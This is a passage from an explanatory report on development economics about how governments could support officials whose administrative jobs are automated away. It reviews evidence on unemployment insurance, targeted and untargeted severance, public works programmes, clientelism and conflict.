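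The World Bank recommends benefits that stay with people when they change jobs. Rwanda's EjoHeza, a voluntary savings scheme that works by mobile phone and has no minimum contribution, took five years to reach three million savers. People who have never had an employer can join, including those who never get a state job, but it gives them no income now, only savings for later.

### Insurance against losing a job

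Unemployment insurance would be the obvious replacement for a lost salary, but no low-income country has it, according to *Job Displacement Insurance in Developing Countries* by Gerard, Gonzaga and Naritomi. Most governments instead require severance pay, a lump sum at dismissal. Poorer countries that do have unemployment insurance require workers to contribute for longer than rich countries do and pay benefits for a shorter time.

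The best evidence on what happens to uninsured workers comes from Brazil. Household spending dropped sharply when workers without benefits lost a formal job, and when benefits ran out for those who had them. Many who lost jobs found informal work, but it usually paid much less, and others found nothing. Workers who had lost their jobs were more likely to commit crimes, including domestic violence, and to be hospitalized or die, and their children did worse at school. Unemployment insurance reduced some of these harms. In Mauritius, spending fell even further after job loss than in Brazil.

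In Ethiopia, young women who had lost their first factory job cut their spending less because relatives replaced a good part of their earnings. A dismissed official might get less of this help if the state salary had been supporting several relatives.

The cost of such insurance depends on how quickly people find new formal jobs. Gerard and colleagues express it as

months in formal work per layoff × contribution per month = monthly benefit × months of benefit

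Suppose people work for 50 months between layoffs and then draw 60% of their wage for five months. Unemployment insurance then needs a contribution of 0.6 × 5 / 50, or 6% of wages. If formal jobs are scarce and people draw the benefit for ten months, it needs 12%. Some people collect benefits while working informally, but in Brazil the resulting waste was smaller than comparable estimates for the United States, because many people would have taken a long time to find a formal job even without benefits.

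Unemployment insurance has two weaknesses when automation eliminates administrative jobs. Contributions from steady employment can cover a few layoffs at a time, but not easily thousands of officials dismissed in one year. Claimants must also prove that they lost a job, which excludes people who were never hired.

### The same offer to everyone

Governments that can't dismiss officials, or don't dare to, often pay them to leave. The usual offer is a multiple of the last salary, open to anyone who wants it. Rama (1997), in *Efficient Public Sector Downsizing*, explains that this tends to remove the wrong people, because those who lose least by leaving accept first, and they are often the hardest-working.

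In a hypothetical office, five officials each earn 100 a year. Each official's loss from leaving is the gap between this salary and their pay elsewhere, added up over five years. The government offers each of them 200, or two years' pay.

| Official | Pay elsewhere | Loss over five years | Accepts 200? | Payment above the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 95 | 25 | Yes | 175 |
| Computer technician | 80 | 100 | Yes | 100 |
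| Procurement officer | 65 | 175 | Yes | 25 |
| Records clerk | 40 | 300 | No | None |
| Typist | 30 | 350 | No | None |

The government pays the three leavers 600 in total, twice what they lose by leaving. It keeps the clerk and the typist, whose work software could do, and has nobody to maintain the software. An offer of just over 350 each would persuade the typist to leave, but all five workers would take it, and the total would exceed 1,750. Compensating only the clerk and the typist for what they would lose would cost 650.

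Rama adds that real pay scales worsen the problem, because a multiple of salary overpays professionals, who gain least from government pay, and offers too little to tempt those at the bottom, where surplus posts are more common. Losses from leaving also tend to be larger for women, for people with little schooling or long service, and for those with large families. Studies that Rama cites suggest that basing offers on such characteristics could cut the total cost by 20% or more. Another option is to offer better-paid fixed-term contracts to people who give up their tenure, which would attract hard-working staff but not those who value security most.

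Rehiring followed many government buyouts, and there is some evidence that it also happens after privatization. *Privatization and Labor Force Restructuring around the World* (2003), which examined 400 companies, found that voluntary departures before a sale made the new private owners more likely to rehire the same workers.

Ecuador's central bank tried untargeted severance and then targeted severance. In 1992 it offered departing staff up to 30 times the country's annual income per person, without choosing who should go. Employees rushed to apply before the offer ended, work suffered, and 1,400 of the 5,800 left. Congress investigated, and the bank's chairman lost the job. In 1994 the bank first worked out which functions it needed and sorted its staff into three groups. It made no offer to the people it needed to keep and let the middle group choose. It told the redundant group that new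 laws would soon end their job security and that any later offer would be much worse. Everyone in that group agreed to go, for at most ten times annual income per person, though the threat meant their choice was hardly voluntary. In total, another 1,400 people left in this round.

A government that automates carefully would know which posts the software had replaced before offering anyone money, so it could avoid the bank's first mistake. Rama's objection on fairness would still apply, because public employees are usually not poor and money spent on generous packages can't go to people who are.

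### Guaranteed work

Public works programmes pay people, usually for a limited time, to build rural roads, clean drains or plant trees. According to the World Bank's *Innovations in Public Work* (2026), they account for more than 20% of social assistance spending in low-income countries, so many governments already know how to run them.

Alik-Lagrange and Imbert (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Public Works Programs* and found that public works programmes support poor households' incomes but have little lasting effect on employment. Summarising the review in the World Bank's *The jobs illusion*, Imbert concludes that in most contexts the programmes do not create jobs. In a trial in Côte d'Ivoire, every participant was in work five months into the programme, compared with 85% of the comparison group, but a year after it ended there was no visible difference in employment between the two groups.

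Whether public work reduces poverty more than cash depends on the local labour market. In Addis Ababa, Ethiopia's capital, a public works scheme pushed up private wages. With that gain included, the scheme raised poor people's incomes more than cash transfers on the same budget would have. In the Indian state of Bihar, where work was scarce, the country's rural jobs programme did not raise private wages, and sharing the money equally among everyone would have reduced poverty more. Many people in Bihar who wanted the guaranteed work also did not get it.

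Guaranteed work programmes suit clerks badly. Governments require hard manual work partly to discourage people with better options, which keeps the money for the poor. This requirement discourages a graduate who has spent three years preparing for an examination. The programmes could still help families who depended on an official's salary, if some members are able and willing to do the work.

### Standing as well as income

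State jobs also affect people's standing in their family and neighbourhood, and whom they can marry. The men in Tamil Nadu who graduated into the hiring freeze married later, but the survey can't separate the effect of lower status from that of lower income. Mangal's estimate that benefits other than the wage make up at least two-thirds of a state job's value doesn't separate status from security either.

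No study seems to have measured how much standing graduates lose when a state job disappears, or whether any substitute restores it. The closest evidence is on the benefits of having any work at all. In the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, paid work improved refugees' psychological well-being more than cash alone did. Participants in the Côte d'Ivoire programme reported more pride and more hope about the future. But refugees have very few other ways to spend their days, and work that gives them purpose might embarrass a graduate whose classmates work in ministries. If cash makes up for none of the lost status, even a payment equal to the whole salary could leave people angry.

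### What happens when people need politicians less

Income support may also change how people deal with politicians. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) tested this in the dry north-east of Brazil, where households short of water have often traded their votes for help from local politicians. The researchers randomly chose which homes would get a water cistern, in 425 clusters of neighbouring households across 40 municipalities. The sample was 1,308 households, 615 of which got a cistern, according to *Is vulnerability a determining factor in clientelism?*, a summary by the Brazilian research institute IDP.

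Families with cisterns asked politicians for fewer private favours, and the drop was larger among people who probably already had an arrangement with a politician for such favours. These families also gave fewer votes to incumbent mayors. Good rains, which also make households less vulnerable, had effects in the same direction. Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom independently reproduced the main results in *A Comment on "Vulnerability and Clientelism" (2022)*.

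Mayors cannot take back a cistern after an election, but they can stop a cash payment or end a contract. The trial is therefore good evidence on the effect of secure protection, but weaker evidence on benefits that officials can withdraw. The trial also covered rural households that asked for favours such as medicine or building materials. State employees have more to lose, and their dependence on politicians might be harder to weaken.

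### Work, expected money and violence

India's rural work guarantee offers a test of whether protection prevents violence. Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict?*, studied the scheme's effect on conflict. Maoist insurgents were active in many of the districts, and violence tended to rise after a poor monsoon had cut farm incomes. In simplified form, the comparison was

violence = a + b × monsoon rainfall

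for the years before and after the scheme began. Before it, b was negative, so less rain meant more violence. Afterwards the link disappeared. Fetzer attributes this to the guarantee, which gave people another income in bad years, and found that conflict stayed lower.

Other studies differ on the scheme's overall effect. Alik-Lagrange and Imbert cite one that found less Maoist violence only in states that ran the programme well, and another that found more violence after it began. The increase may have come from insurgents and the government fighting over the programme's money, or from villagers becoming more willing to help the police, who then stepped up operations. Both explanations are compatible with Fetzer's result, because protection could reduce the effect of bad harvests while other kinds of fighting went on.

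In Liberia, Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan ran a trial with men who had much closer ties to violence than government clerks do. Most were former fighters who lived from illegal mining or had occupied rubber plantations. A charity offered a randomly chosen group farm training, counselling and supplies to start farming. Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted earned more from farming and spent fewer hours on illegal work. They also showed less interest in fighting for pay in the war that had broken out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire. Men who had not received their supplies and were expecting a cash payment instead reduced their illegal and mercenary activity the most.

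Expecting a payment seems to have restrained these men more than money they had already spent. This fits Rosenfeld's finding that middle-class state employees in Moscow protested more around retirement age. A ruler who wants calm would therefore do better to pay dismissed officials monthly than in a lump sum, as long as they believe the payments will continue. But former fighters and educated clerks have very different options, and the Liberian trial measured illegal work and recruitment, not protests against a government.

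### Why some rulers would resist a wider safety net

The cistern trial also suggests that politicians who trade help for votes lose when households become more secure. The online appendix to *Vulnerability and Clientelism* describes the theory behind the trial, in which these politicians have a reason to undermine policies for the poor because people with reliable protection have less need to trade their votes for help.

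The same reasoning applies to officials. Suppose an official earns 100 from the state, could find no other work, and brings the ruler political support worth 90. If the country introduces an unemployment benefit of 40, the official would lose 60 by being dismissed instead of 100. If political support falls in proportion, it drops to 54, below the 80 needed to keep a post from being automated in the earlier example. The benefit therefore reduces the official's risk of poverty but makes dismissal more likely. Including the cost of the benefit in the calculation would delay some dismissals, especially if the ruler had to pay it for years.

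As with software, a finance minister might welcome this change while a party boss might oppose it. The boss might also prefer to control the safety net. In Ethiopia, households with personal ties to local politicians received 28% more from the main rural public works programme. In the Indian state of West Bengal, village councils run by the ruling party sent more of the work guarantee's money to villages that had voted for the party, which helped it in the next local elections.

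Such control doesn't always win votes. Districts that had India's work guarantee for longer were less likely to vote for the Congress party, whose government had launched it, and its allies, especially where states ran it badly. National leaders may still have reason to build a safety net that local politicians can't control, as India's government did with its wage payments. A president who relies on those politicians has much less reason to do so.
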